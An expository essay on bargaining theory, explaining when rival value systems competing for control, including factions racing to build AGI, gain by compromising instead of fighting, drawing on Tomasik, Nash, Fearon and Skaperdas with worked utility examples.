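# Gains from compromise between value systems that compete for power

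## What does it mean to say that rivals can gain by compromising?

Two groups with incompatible aims that compete for power can fight until one controls everything, or they can settle on a compromise. The idea of gains from compromise is that there is often a settlement that each group should prefer to fighting, judging only by its own aims. Economists call the benefit that both sides get from an exchange "gains from trade". Here the traders are rival value systems (sets of aims that a person, group or other agent tries to realise), and they exchange control over what happens. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gave the argument this form, drawing on older work in bargaining theory and the study of war.

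Tomasik's opening case has two factions. Deep ecologists want to keep the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the pain of the animals in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that pain, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Both are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, because whoever builds it first can impose its values on everything that follows. The example would work equally well with any other source of total power. From here on, "contest" means a struggle like this one, in which the winner gets full control and the loser gets nothing. The factions have equal resources, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If total victory is worth 100 to each side and total defeat is worth 0, each side's expected value is 50.

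The factions can instead look for a compromise in the details of what each wants. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites and cockroaches. Some might accept lifelike robot animals that do not suffer when a predator eats them, or simulated wildlife that leaves out the computations that would amount to suffering. So the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists will miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory. The welfarists also get 60, so each faction has 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from the contest.

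These figures are assumed, and the case for compromise depends mostly on the ecologists' 60. If the ecologists valued all animals equally and placed no value on robots or simulations, losing 60% of the animals would leave them with 40, ten points less than they could expect from fighting. The deal works because there are many ways to reduce wild suffering, and the welfarists can choose the ones the ecologists mind least.

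Tomasik's other example has smaller stakes. A legislature debates whether to ban a company's method of training robots, which is very effective but painful to them. The two sides agree to let the company keep using the method where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This stops most of the suffering while allowing the most valuable uses to continue. Tomasik compares the debate to present-day disputes over animal testing.

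### What the numbers mean

A score of 60 is a utility in the technical sense that John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took over from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It summarises choices between gambles. Nash imagines a Mr. Smith who might receive a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or whichever of the two a coin toss selects. Suppose Smith can compare any two such prospects, ranks them without going round in circles, and does not mind swapping one prospect for another that he likes equally well. Given these conditions and one of continuity, there is a way to assign numbers to prospects so that the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its prizes, each weighted by its probability:

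u[pA + (1 − p)B] = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

That weighted average is the expected utility of the gamble. For the ecologists, the contest has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

Saying that the deal is worth 60 to the ecologists therefore means that they would be indifferent between the deal and a gamble with a 60% chance of total victory and a 40% chance of total defeat. The contest is the same kind of gamble, but with a 50% chance of each outcome, so anyone who scores the deal at 60 prefers it to the contest by definition. The open question is whether any available deal deserves a score that high.

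The scale has no natural zero or unit. Nash notes that if a set of numbers u describes a party's choices correctly, so does au + b for any positive a. Setting defeat at 0 and victory at 100 is a convention, applied to each party separately. If all the welfarists' numbers were multiplied by ten, victory would be worth 1,000, the deal 600 and the contest 500, and their choices would stay the same. So "60 each" does not mean that the two factions are equally happy or have made equal sacrifices. One might care passionately about the outcome and the other only mildly, and both scales would still run from 0 to 100. Nor does adding the two 60s together show that total welfare has risen from 100 to 120. Each party's own comparison between the deal and the contest still holds after rescaling.

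The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties expect if they make no deal, which for the ecologists and welfarists is (50, 50). In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Alvin Roth (1977) represents Nash's problem by this point and the set of all utility pairs that feasible agreements would produce. A move from (50, 50) to (60, 60) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

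The frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set. It shows the most that one party can get for each level the other gets. In Tomasik's illustrative formula, if the welfarists have utility w, the ecologists can have at most 100 − w²/100. With the welfarists at 50, the ecologists can reach 75; with the welfarists at 60, they can reach 64. On this curve, the deal of 60 each is better than fighting but could be improved, since the ecologists could gain four more points without any loss to the welfarists. If the two factions fight and the welfarists win with probability p, the factions expect 100p and 100(1 − p). As p runs from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a straight line between the two total victories. Tomasik's frontier is concave down, so it bows outward above that line, and the gap between the line and the curve represents the possible gains from compromise. He thinks we should expect such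 a shape whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. That is a conjecture about what people and other agents value, and the formula only illustrates it.

The remaining notion is attitude to risk. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) loosely describes a risk-averse party as one that prefers half of whatever is at stake to a fifty-fifty chance at all or nothing. A risk-neutral party is indifferent between the two. The stake must be something that can be measured out, such as land, money or habitat. If half the habitat would give the ecologists 75 points out of 100, they are risk-averse over habitat, probably because they protect what they treasure most first and each further tract adds less. Nobody is risk-averse over utility itself, because the scale already accounts for attitude to risk: it is constructed so that 50 points for certain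 is as good as an even chance of 100 or 0.

### The claim, stated exactly

Suppose party i would win the contest with probability pᵢ, and fighting itself causes no losses. The contest is then worth 100pᵢ to that party. Rivals can gain by compromising if some feasible deal gives every party i at least 100pᵢ and at least one party more. If fighting causes losses, the contest is worth less than 100pᵢ, so each party can accept less in a deal.

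This claim is about what each side can expect to gain before anyone knows who would win. Whoever would have won gets less from the deal than from victory. Half the time the ecologists would have won, and the deal leaves them 40 points worse off. The other half they would have lost, and it leaves them 60 points better off, so their average gain is 10. A party that already knows it will win expects 100, and no deal can improve on that. Nash took this distinction further when he allowed that a fair bargain might be a random draw that leaves only one side better off in the end. A lottery settlement is a peaceful draw of this kind, in which rivals agree to let chance decide who takes control.

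The gain from compromise is easier to see when conflict is costly. Fearon points out that after a war, both sides could have been better off with the same result and no destruction, so even the victor has something to regret. The contest between ecologists and welfarists is costless, so the victor has nothing to regret, and the whole gain from compromise comes from exchanging an uncertain 100 for a certain 60.

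Tomasik argues that compromise benefits even someone who gives the other side's goals no moral weight, or who finds them worrying. He has strong reservations about space colonisation, for instance, but would let others pursue it because they care about it a great deal, in the hope that they will keep safeguards against future suffering in return. The usual pleas for tolerance, by contrast, ask people to see some merit in what their opponents want. His argument also differs from arguments about how to resolve factual disagreements. Two people who dispute whether gun control reduces violent crime may converge as they pool their evidence, but Tomasik's factions could know everything about wild animals and still want opposite things done with them.

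A party gains from compromise only if the deal gives it more than it could expect from the contest, so what it can demand depends on how likely it is to win. The deal at 60 each suited the ecologists when the sides were evenly matched, but if they would win four times in five, they could expect 80 from the contest, and accepting 60 would be a mistake. Tomasik accepts the unwelcome consequence that such bargains weight people by their power instead of giving everyone an equal say, and he sees no way around it. Those with no power to contest the outcome, including the wild animals themselves, count only if some party happens to care about them.

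### Where the argument comes from

The framework comes from Nash's 1950 article on two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His examples, all economic, were a sole seller facing a sole buyer, trade between two nations, and an employer negotiating with a union. He derived a rule that selects one division of the gains, which matters once rivals have agreed to settle and must decide how much each gets. To simplify the problem, he assumed that neither individual can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This assumption fits a struggle for power badly, because factions can hurt each other. To apply the model there, one has to take the expected result of the contest as given and use it as the starting point for bargaining.

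Fearon argued that, under broad conditions, there is some negotiated settlement that both states in a dispute would prefer to war. Many scholars had explained why wars recur despite their costs by showing that a war can look worthwhile to the leaders who start it. Fearon replied that this is not enough, because a theory of war between rational states must also explain what stops them from finding or agreeing to a settlement they would both prefer. Tomasik also cites him for the point that the terms of settlement should roughly match each side's odds of winning.

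The emphasis on risk came from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas Tomasik says he drew on heavily. Tomasik credits him with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation, citing Shulman's abstract for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. Tomasik's essay dates from July 2013 and was last revised in February 2018. It contributed mainly by treating value systems as the bargainers, where Nash had used traders and Fearon had used states. Some of these value systems might one day compete for very large stakes. Tomasik uses what he calls toy examples and does not measure whether anyone's values have the shape his curves assume.

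### The premises

Rivals can gain by compromising only if the frontier bows outward or the contest itself destroys something of value, as Tomasik concedes in a footnote. Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, both are risk-neutral, and they compete in a contest that destroys nothing, with odds of two to one in favour of paperclips. A guaranteed split of two thirds to one third is worth exactly as much to each agent as its chance of getting everything, so both are indifferent between settling and fighting.

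The rivals must also roughly agree about the odds. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each put their own chance of victory at 70%. Each will reject any deal that gives it less than 70, but on Tomasik's curve, a deal that gives the welfarists 70 gives the ecologists at most 51. No deal satisfies both, even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

Finally, each side has to believe that the other will keep the deal. Courts and contracts provide much of that assurance in peaceful societies. Tomasik expects it to be far harder to get where one faction may end up with no opposition. Welfarists who had agreed to 60 could take the rest if they later gained sole control. Ecologists who saw this coming would have a reason to fight at once, while their chance of winning was still one in two.

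## When does a certain share beat a chance at everything?

Suppose for now that the contest destroys nothing, the rivals agree on the odds, and each can trust the other to keep a deal. A compromise can then only replace an uncertain result with a certain one. Both sides should want that exchange if the frontier of possible outcomes lies above their expected payoffs from fighting.

### The frontier and the straight line

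On a graph with the animal welfarists' utility, a, on the horizontal axis and the deep ecologists' utility, d, on the vertical axis, every possible contest is a point on the straight line d = 100 − a between the two total victories. The contest is at (50, 50) if p, the welfarists' chance of winning, is 0.5, and at (20, 80) if p is 0.2.

Moving straight up from the contest's point raises the ecologists' utility and leaves the welfarists' unchanged. If the frontier lies above the contest's point, the ecologists can gain without any loss to the welfarists. The two sides can then share that gain by moving slightly down the frontier, so both do strictly better than in the contest. If the frontier lies below the contest's point, any deal that gives the welfarists as much as they expect from fighting gives the ecologists less than they expect from fighting. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus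 Fighting*, sets the same condition for two armed adversaries, who can settle if the frontier lies at or above the disagreement point.

On Tomasik's illustrative frontier, d = 100 − a²/100, this condition holds at all odds. The curve is a − a²/100 points above the line, or 100p(1 − p) in terms of the odds. This gain shrinks as the result becomes easier to predict, from 25 points at even odds to 16 when one side has a four-in-five chance and just under 1 when one side is 99% sure to win.

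When the welfarists score 60, the other faction scores 40 on the line and 64 on the curve, so the deal of 60 each lies between the two. The factions could reach equal scores of up to about 61.8. Each side prefers a certain 60 to any contest it would win less than 60% of the time, so both prefer the deal as long as the welfarists' chance of winning is between 40% and 60%.

### Where the curve comes from

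Tomasik assumed his curve, but a frontier can also be derived from how each side values shares of a prize, as in Fearon's model of war. Fearon represents the issues in dispute as a line from 0 to 1, which can be thought of as the proportion of the territory between two states that the first state controls. For the factions, let x be the welfarists' share of a divisible prize, such as land, and 1 − x the ecologists' share. Each side values its share on a scale from 0 for nothing to 100 for the whole prize. The frontier consists of the pairs of utilities produced as x runs from 0 to 1.

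Suppose first that both sides are linear in resources, so that a share x is worth 100x. Half the prize is worth 50 to each side, the same as an even chance of getting all of it. Every other split also falls on the straight line, so the frontier and the line coincide. Each side is indifferent between fighting and taking a share equal to its chance of winning. Many economic models of conflict rely on this equivalence. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) explains that a modeller who assumes risk neutrality can read the same number as either a party's chance of winning or its share of the prize. Tomasik's paperclip maker and staple maker are in this position, which is why he concedes in his footnote that they have nothing strictly to gain.

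Now suppose each side values a share of the prize at 100 times the square root of that share. The first tenth is worth 32 points and the last tenth is worth 5. An even split gives each side 71 points, while an even contest gives each an expected 50. The two sides' utilities from a split satisfy a² + d² = 10,000, so the frontier is a quarter circle. It lies above the line of expected utilities from a contest, except where one side is certain to win.

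If each side values a share at 100 points times the square of that share, the first tenth is worth 1 point and the last tenth 19. An even split then gives each side 25 points, half of what it expects from an even contest. On a graph of the two sides' payoffs, every sure split that gives both sides something falls below the straight line joining the two outcomes where one side takes everything. Any sure split therefore leaves at least one side worse off than a costless contest would. The best these rivals could do is agree to a lottery with the same odds as the contest, which would be worth as much to them as a costless contest.

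### Why diminishing returns are enough

The square-root result holds for any values with diminishing returns. The value of a share can be drawn as a curve that rises from 0 to 100 and gets flatter as the share grows. A straight line joining the ends of this curve has height 100p at the share p, which is the expected value of the contest to a party with chance p of winning. The curve's height at p is the value of receiving that share for certain. Because the curve keeps getting flatter, it lies above the line between its ends, so the certain share is worth more than the gamble. The same reasoning applies to the rival, whose chance of winning is 1 − p. The shares p and 1 − p add up to the whole prize, so the two sides can divide it in proportion to their chances of winning, and both strictly prefer this to fighting.

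Garfinkel and Skaperdas prove the result for two parties who first spend resources on weapons and then either divide their joint output or fight over it. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, they assume that fighting destroys none of the output. Let F be the total output and U a party's utility, with diminishing returns to output. For any chance of winning p strictly between 0 and 1,

U(pF) > p·U(F) + (1 − p)·U(0)

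The left side is the value of a settlement that gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning, and the right side is the expected value of war. The inequality holds whatever the parties have already spent on weapons.

Fearon's theorem also covers linear values, but only because he assumes that war costs each side something. When he drops that assumption, he requires both sides to be risk-averse, although one risk-averse side can be enough.

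The argument also applies to parties that don't mind risk. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider two countries that contest land and use it to produce goods, where each additional acre adds less to output. Suppose a country's harvest in tons is the square root of its acreage, so that 100 acres yield 10 tons and 50 acres yield about 7. A country that cares only about its average harvest still prefers 50 acres for certain to an even chance of 100 acres or none, because the gamble yields 5 tons on average. Skaperdas gets the same result when the rivals can divide all the inputs to production and smaller operations produce more per unit of input.

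The country in this example is risk-averse about land and risk-neutral about grain, which supports Fearon's point that an attitude to risk is relative to some underlying measure. The frontier doesn't depend on that measure, because it shows only the countries' utilities. Measuring the land by its fertility instead of its area would change the value of a "half share" for both countries, but each possible border would still give them the same pair of utilities.

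### Increasing returns

Tomasik expects diminishing returns because a party with limited control can satisfy its most important concerns first. This reasoning works when the value of one use does not depend on how much else the party controls, because each use the party adds is then worth no more than the one before.

A chance at everything can beat a certain share when resources are worth more together than apart. Tomasik imagines an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so that dividing its matter between two equal brains would halve the total value. If M is all the matter that the rivals are competing for, an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2 to this agent, while half the matter for certain is worth (M/2)², or M²/4. The agent should therefore prefer the contest. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the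 possibility. More ordinary values can also behave this way over part of their range. For a political party that wants to pass laws, the seat that completes a majority is worth far more than the seat before it.

Fearon doubts that many leaders have had a taste for the risks of war, and names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, who would accept a series of bets that can be expected to end with the destruction of the state and the regime. This argument is strongest when wars recur, because someone who stakes everything on each of ten fair coin tosses has only about one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. But a struggle for permanent control happens once, so a taste for risk need not lead to ruin through repetition, and the agent with the squared brain makes no mistake by its own standard when it chooses to fight.

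### When the two sides value the prize differently

When the rivals' values differ in shape, a simple test is to find the smallest share each side would accept in place of the contest. If the two minimums add up to less than the whole prize, the sides can divide the remainder so that both gain. If they add up to more, no certain split will satisfy both.

At even odds of winning everything, each side wants a share that it values at least half as much as the whole prize. If a side's value grows with the square root of its share, a quarter of the prize is enough, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If value is proportional to the share, the side needs half the prize. If value grows with the square of the share, it needs about 71%, because 0.71 squared is roughly 0.5.

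| First side's values | Second side's values | Minimum shares at even odds | What the first side gets in a sure deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Square root | 25% + 25% | 25% to 75% |
| Linear | Square root | 50% + 25% | 50% to 75% |
| Linear | Linear | 50% + 50% | 50%, with no gain to either side |
| Squared | Square root | 71% + 25% | 71% to 75% |
| Squared | Linear | 71% + 50% | No sure deal |
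| Squared | Squared | 71% + 71% | No sure deal |

Pairing linear with square-root values produces exactly Tomasik's frontier. If the welfarists have square-root values, they value a share x at a = 100√x, so x = a²/10,000. Linear ecologists value the remaining share at 100(1 − x), which is 100 − a²/100. Tomasik describes both factions as having diminishing returns, but his curve can arise when only one does. This pairing also allows a gain from compromise at all odds. A linear side with chance p of winning needs a share p to match its chance at everything, while its rival needs only (1 − p)², which is less than the 1 − p that remains.

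Tomasik makes the same point with insurance. An insurance company is roughly neutral about gains or losses of a few million dollars, while its customers are risk-averse. A customer will therefore pay somewhat more than the average loss to be rid of the risk, and the company will accept it at that price. In the contest, the linear side is like the insurer. At even odds, it can take up to three quarters of the prize without leaving its rival worse off than if they had fought.

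The pairing of squared and square-root values is the most informative case, because the answer depends on the odds. Let p be the chance that the side with squared values would win. That side needs a share of √p, and its rival needs (1 − p)². A sure split can make both better off only if

√p + (1 − p)² < 1

The two sides of this inequality are equal when p is about 0.38. Below that, no sure split is acceptable to both sides. With p at 25%, for example, the side with squared values demands half the prize and its rival demands 56%, which adds up to more than the whole. Above 38%, some splits are acceptable to both. At even odds, a split of 73% to 27% gives the side with squared values about 53 points and its rival about 52, slightly more than the 50 each would expect from the contest. An even split would fail because it would give the side with squared values only 25 points.

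This frontier starts below the straight line, crosses it where the side with squared values has 38 points and its rival has 62, and stays above it until that side wins everything. Although the frontier is not concave down, it allows mutually beneficial deals at more than half of the possible odds. A frontier that bows outward along its whole length guarantees a gain at any odds, but two particular rivals only need the frontier to be above the line at the odds they face. Evidence that one side likes to gamble does not by itself rule out a settlement, because the other side's dislike of gambling may be strong enough to outweigh it.

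If both sides have increasing returns and lose nothing by fighting, each needs a share larger than its chance of winning, so no division satisfies both. In the lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, Mesterton-Gibbons plots the range of acceptable deals when both sides value a share x at x to the power ρ, where a higher ρ means a greater taste for risk. He finds acceptable deals at ρ = 1.5 but none at ρ = 2. His example assumes that each side loses a fifth of the value of victory by fighting. Without that loss, there would be no acceptable deal at ρ = 1.5 either.

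A party's willingness to gamble can also depend on the size of the share it is offered. *A Preference for War*, by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager, reports a survey experiment on how war, compromise and a foreign government's rhetoric affect a president's approval ratings. It finds that in certain conflicts the public judges a settlement by its fairness. A leader who wants to maximise approval then prefers an equitable division, but would rather take a risk than accept a smaller share. Gottfried and Trager conclude that such leaders do not have the risk-averse preferences over shares that much of the rationalist literature on war assumes. The experiment measures only voters' approval, and leaders may weigh other things, but it is direct evidence against treating diminishing returns as a safe default.

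Such leaders can still sometimes agree. Suppose that each leader values an even split at 80 and the whole at 100. Below half, a share x is worth 320x², so its value drops quickly as the share shrinks. Above half, the value rises in a straight line. A leader with a 10% chance of winning would reject a 10% share, which is worth only about 3 points, and would need about 18% to agree. A rival with a 90% chance would settle for 75%, because half already provides most of the value. Any deal that gives the weaker side between 18% and 25% is therefore better for both than the contest. In this example, a concern for fairness rules out a split that matches the odds but still allows one that is more generous to the weaker side.

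### Opposed values and zero-sum contests

The cases above show that Tomasik's conjecture is too strong as a general rule. It predicts a concave-down frontier whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. Two sides with squared values are not complete opposites, because both prefer an even contest to an even split, but this shared preference for fighting puts the frontier below the straight line. When two sets of values are not complete opposites, it follows only that some possible outcome lies above or below the line.

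The paperclip and staple makers' aims are not opposed in themselves, since the paperclip maker does not object to staples, only to losing the metal. But if both can use all the metal equally well and none goes to waste, every gain in paperclips is a loss in staples. The two makers are then exactly opposed over the possible outcomes, and their frontier is straight. How far two value systems conflict therefore depends partly on which outcomes are possible, not only on their stated aims.

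The conjecture remains reasonable as an expectation about people. Most value systems contain some aims that matter more than others, and a compromise can often protect each side's most important aims. Rivals may also want different resources, in which case they can gain by trading even if both value each resource linearly.

Two parties whose values are complete opposites provably have nothing to gain from compromise. Two parties are strictly opposed if, whenever one prefers one prospect to another, the other has the reverse preference, for gambles as well as sure outcomes. Suppose the welfarists score a deal at 60. This means they are indifferent between the deal and a gamble with a 60% chance of their total victory. The ecologists must be indifferent too, because if they preferred either prospect, the welfarists would have to prefer the other. The gamble gives the ecologists a 40% chance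 of victory, so they score the deal at 40. The same reasoning works for any other score, so every deal falls on the line where the two utilities add up to 100, and one side can gain only if the other loses.

The requirement about gambles is essential. Two sides with square-root values disagree about every pair of sure splits, since more land for one means less for the other, but both gain 21 points by dividing the land evenly instead of fighting for it. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) note in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* that opposition over the basic outcomes of a game generally does not carry over to gambles on them. Their paper gives the most general proof so far of a claim that game theorists had used since the 1950s. The proof assumes less than the argument above, because it considers only the gambles that two players can create by randomising their own moves independently.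 If the players are strictly opposed over all of those gambles, one player's utility must equal the other's multiplied by a negative number, plus a constant.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' utilities add up to zero in every outcome. The name is slightly misleading, because the sum depends on the arbitrary scales used to measure the utilities. If the welfarists' victory counted as 200 instead of 100, the line of outcomes would run from (200, 0) to (0, 100) and the sum would vary along it, but there would still be nothing to gain from compromise. The online essay *zero sum is a misnomer* therefore proposes describing these games as ones whose outcomes all fall on a downward-sloping straight line, which remains true after rescaling.

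Rescaling a party's scores cannot create or remove gains, because it moves the frontier and the expected result of the contest together. Taking the square root of a linear party's scores, which is a nonlinear change, would make its frontier look bowed, but the new scores could no longer be used to predict which gambles the party would accept.

Strict opposition rules out gains from compromise only if it extends to the damage the contest causes. The ecologists would rather win with the land intact than with part of it ruined, so welfarists who are strictly opposed to them must prefer that an ecologist victory ruin part of the land. Two factions that would both rather avoid the damage are not strictly opposed, even if they disagree about who should win and about every possible division of the land.

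## What does the cost of fighting change?

The paperclip maker and the staple maker had nothing to gain from a deal because their contest destroyed nothing. If fighting uses up some of the metal, both should prefer to settle, even though neither minds risk. Fearon built his model of war around such losses.

### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize that they can divide at any point between 0 and 1. A settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. If both sides are linear in resources, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A therefore prefers any settlement in which x is more than p − cA. B prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means that x is less than p + cB. Both sides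 prefer a settlement to war whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB

These settlements make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. A change in the odds moves the range along the line without narrowing it, unless the range reaches one of the line's ends.

Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Each side can pay $20 to go to war and then has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives A between $30 and $70. If A had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and the range would be $60 to $100. If A had a 90% chance, B's chance of victory would be worth only $10, so B would do better to hand over the whole $100 than to spend $20 fighting.

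Costs in this model are relative to the stakes. A cost of 0.2 means that a party values avoiding the fight as much as a fifth of the prize. As Fearon points out, two states with little to gain from defeating each other face high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

In Skaperdas's model, only the loser bears the cost of war, but there is still a bargaining range. With even odds and a cost equal to a fifth of the prize, each side would accept any share above 40%. He expects a wider range to make war less likely even when other conditions favour it, and suggests that this is why the severity of nuclear war has helped to prevent one.

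A wide range of acceptable splits leaves room for some disagreement about the odds. If each side in the $100 example believes it would win 65% of the time, each expects $45 from war, and both still prefer an even split. If each believes it would win 70% of the time, each expects $50, and no split is better than war for both.

Costs can also outweigh a taste for gambling, but they may have to be large. If fighting cost each of the two sides with squared values 20 points, war at even odds would be worth 30 points to each. An even split would be worth only 25, so they would still find no acceptable division. An even split would become as good as war only if fighting cost each side 25 points.

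### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Fearon states three assumptions behind his result. Both states know that there is a true probability that one state would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither state likes to gamble over the prize. The states can divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

A lottery settlement removes the need for two of these assumptions, the one about gambling and the one about division. Suppose the rivals agree to a peaceful draw that gives A the whole prize with probability q and B the whole prize otherwise. On Fearon's scale, total victory is worth 1 and total defeat 0, so the draw is worth q to A and 1 − q to B. The value that either side places on half the prize, or on any other share, makes no difference. Both prefer the draw to war if

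p − cA < q < p + cB

This is the same range as before, except that the parties now bargain over chances of getting everything. If they set q equal to p, each has the same chance of winning as in war and saves its own cost of fighting. The two sides with squared values both gain from such a lottery. At even odds, it is worth 50 points to each, compared with 30 for war and 25 for an even split.

The argument works only if neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake and a victory by lot is as good as a victory by force. Drawing lots is also not always the best settlement, since two sides with diminishing returns do better to divide the prize if they can.

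Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allot construction contracts among the families. Lotteries suit them because new contracts keep coming. A family that loses one draw can hope to win the next, and over many draws the families roughly divide the business. The loser of a single draw for permanent control has no later draw to hope for. In the $100 example, a party that has just lost the draw has nothing, while a war would still be worth $30 to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore treats disputes over indivisible prizes as problems of getting the parties to keep an agreement.

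The draw's odds must also suit both sides. With Fearon's costs, both sides would accept a fair coin if A's chance of winning a war were between 30% and 70%. If A's chance were 80%, it should refuse the coin but accept a draw that gave it an 80% chance. In *When parity promotes peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) studied the case where a fair coin is the only draw on offer. In their model, rivals of similar strength agree to toss the coin, while a much stronger side prefers to fight.

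The experiment only partly supported the model. The option of a coin toss reduced but did not eliminate conflict between players of similar strength. It also reduced conflict between players of very unequal strength, where the model predicts that the stronger player will fight. Evidently some people fought when the coin toss was the better choice, and others accepted the coin toss when they could expect to gain more by fighting.

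### The cost of being ready to fight

The costs in Fearon's model fall only on parties that go to war. Rivals also spend resources preparing for a fight that may never happen, and they don't recover those resources by settling. Settling by a lottery with the same odds as the fight can even encourage this spending, because a party that arms more heavily improves its chance of winning the lottery.

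In the standard contest that Skaperdas uses, each side chooses how much effort to spend before anyone fights or bargains, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the two sides spend e₁ and e₂, the first side wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + e₂). Let the prize be worth V, measure effort in the same units, and suppose that war destroys 20% of the prize. If the sides expect war, the first side's payoff is

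0.8V · e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁

A side gains from spending more effort as long as another unit adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. If it spends e₁ and its rival spends e₂, each extra unit adds about 0.8V · e₂/(e₁ + e₂)². When both spend the same amount e, this simplifies to 0.2V/e, which equals 1 when e is 0.20V, so neither side gains by spending more than that. Each then has an even chance of winning 0.80V, worth 0.40V on average, and expects 0.20V after subtracting its effort.

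If both sides instead expect to settle and to divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, effort earns a share of the whole V rather than of 0.80V. The same calculation gives a return of 0.25V/e, so each side spends 0.25V. Each receives half the prize and keeps 0.25V after subtracting its spending on arms.

Another rule, splitting the surplus, gives each side what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves. A side with probability p of winning receives 0.8V · p plus 0.1V, which is half of the 0.2V that war would have destroyed. The 0.1V does not depend on how heavily the side has armed, so the reward for effort is the same as in war. Each side spends 0.20V, receives half the prize and keeps 0.30V.

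If the sides could bind themselves not to arm at all and divide the prize equally, each would keep 0.50V.

| Outcome | Effort by each side | Prize destroyed | Net payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.20V | 0.20V | 0.20V |
| Division by winning probabilities | 0.25V | None | 0.25V |
| Equal split of the surplus over war | 0.20V | None | 0.30V |
| Binding agreement not to arm, with an equal split | None | None | 0.50V |

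The sides arm most when they divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, because strength then gains them more in bargaining than in war. An extra percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.01V in a settlement but only 0.008V in war. Peace saves each side an average of 0.10V in destruction, but each side uses half of that saving on additional arms.

Most of the waste in this example comes from arming. War consumes 0.60V, of which the fighting destroys 0.20V and the two sides spend 0.40V on arming. The spending doesn't change the odds of winning, since both sides arm equally and their odds would have been even without arms. Splitting the surplus recovers the 0.20V but none of the 0.40V. Fearon's bargaining range begins after the parties have armed, so it leaves out most of what these rivals could save.

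Settlement does not increase arming in every model. In the model from *Economics of Conflict* where the parties contest their joint output, they arm just as much for war as for a settlement that divides the output according to their chances of winning. War lowers both the value of winning and the value of the output a party gives up to make weapons by 20%, so the best amount of arms is the same. In the contest over V, by contrast, war damages only the prize and not the resources a party keeps out of arms.

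Splitting the surplus also does better in the production model. Suppose each party starts with one unit of resources and war again destroys 20%. Each party then spends 0.50 on weapons if it expects war or a division according to winning probabilities, and 0.44 if it expects to split the surplus. The payoffs are 0.40 from war, 0.50 from division according to winning probabilities and 0.56 from splitting the surplus. Without weapons, each would have 1.

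### How the rule of division affects arming

Skaperdas describes such settlements with a single formula. A side with winning probability p receives γp + (1 − γ)/2 of the prize, where γ is the weight on winning probabilities and 1 − γ is the weight on an even split. In the contest over V, each side then spends γV/4 and keeps (2 − γ)V/4. A weight of γ = 1 divides the prize by winning probabilities, and γ = 0.8 gives the equal split of the surplus when war destroys 20% of the prize.

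The parties arm more for a settlement than for war if γ is above 0.8, but the settlement leaves them worse off than war only if γ is above 1.2. A division rule with a γ that high would exaggerate differences in strength, giving a side with a 60% chance of winning more than 62% of the prize. Skaperdas considers such a high weight abnormal. In a one-time contest, an armed settlement is therefore better than war under any ordinary division rule.

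Lower weights are better for both sides. They reduce the reward for arming, and because both sides respond in the same way, neither loses strength relative to the other. *Economics of Conflict* reports that Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos compared several bargaining rules in a more complex model and likewise found that rules that depended more on what the parties could get by fighting led to more arming and lower payoffs. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this makes norms against threats useful, even where no authority can enforce agreements.

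Without some other protection, a norm of splitting the prize equally could not last if either party can still choose war. A weight of zero would divide the prize equally whatever the parties had spent, so neither would have a reason to arm for the negotiations. But the smallest effort is enough to defeat an unarmed rival with certainty, and the 0.80V left after a war is more than the half of V that a party would get from an even split.

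In this example, 0.2 is the lowest weight that removes the temptation to arm secretly and attack. Each side then spends 0.05V on arms and keeps 0.45V. If one side secretly raised its effort to 0.15V and attacked, it would win three times in four and expect 0.60V from the war. Subtracting its effort leaves the same 0.45V. At any lower weight, it would gain by attacking. A norm can thus eliminate three quarters of the arming under an equal split of the surplus, if both sides trust each other to apply it.

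### When fighting does better than an armed settlement

The calculations so far assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), let the damage grow with the quantity of arms. In their basic model, two equally strong parties always arm more heavily when they expect to split the surplus than when they expect to fight. Parties that expect to fight have a reason to limit their arsenals, since each additional weapon increases the damage to the prize. That reason disappears when they expect to settle, because a settlement avoids the damage.

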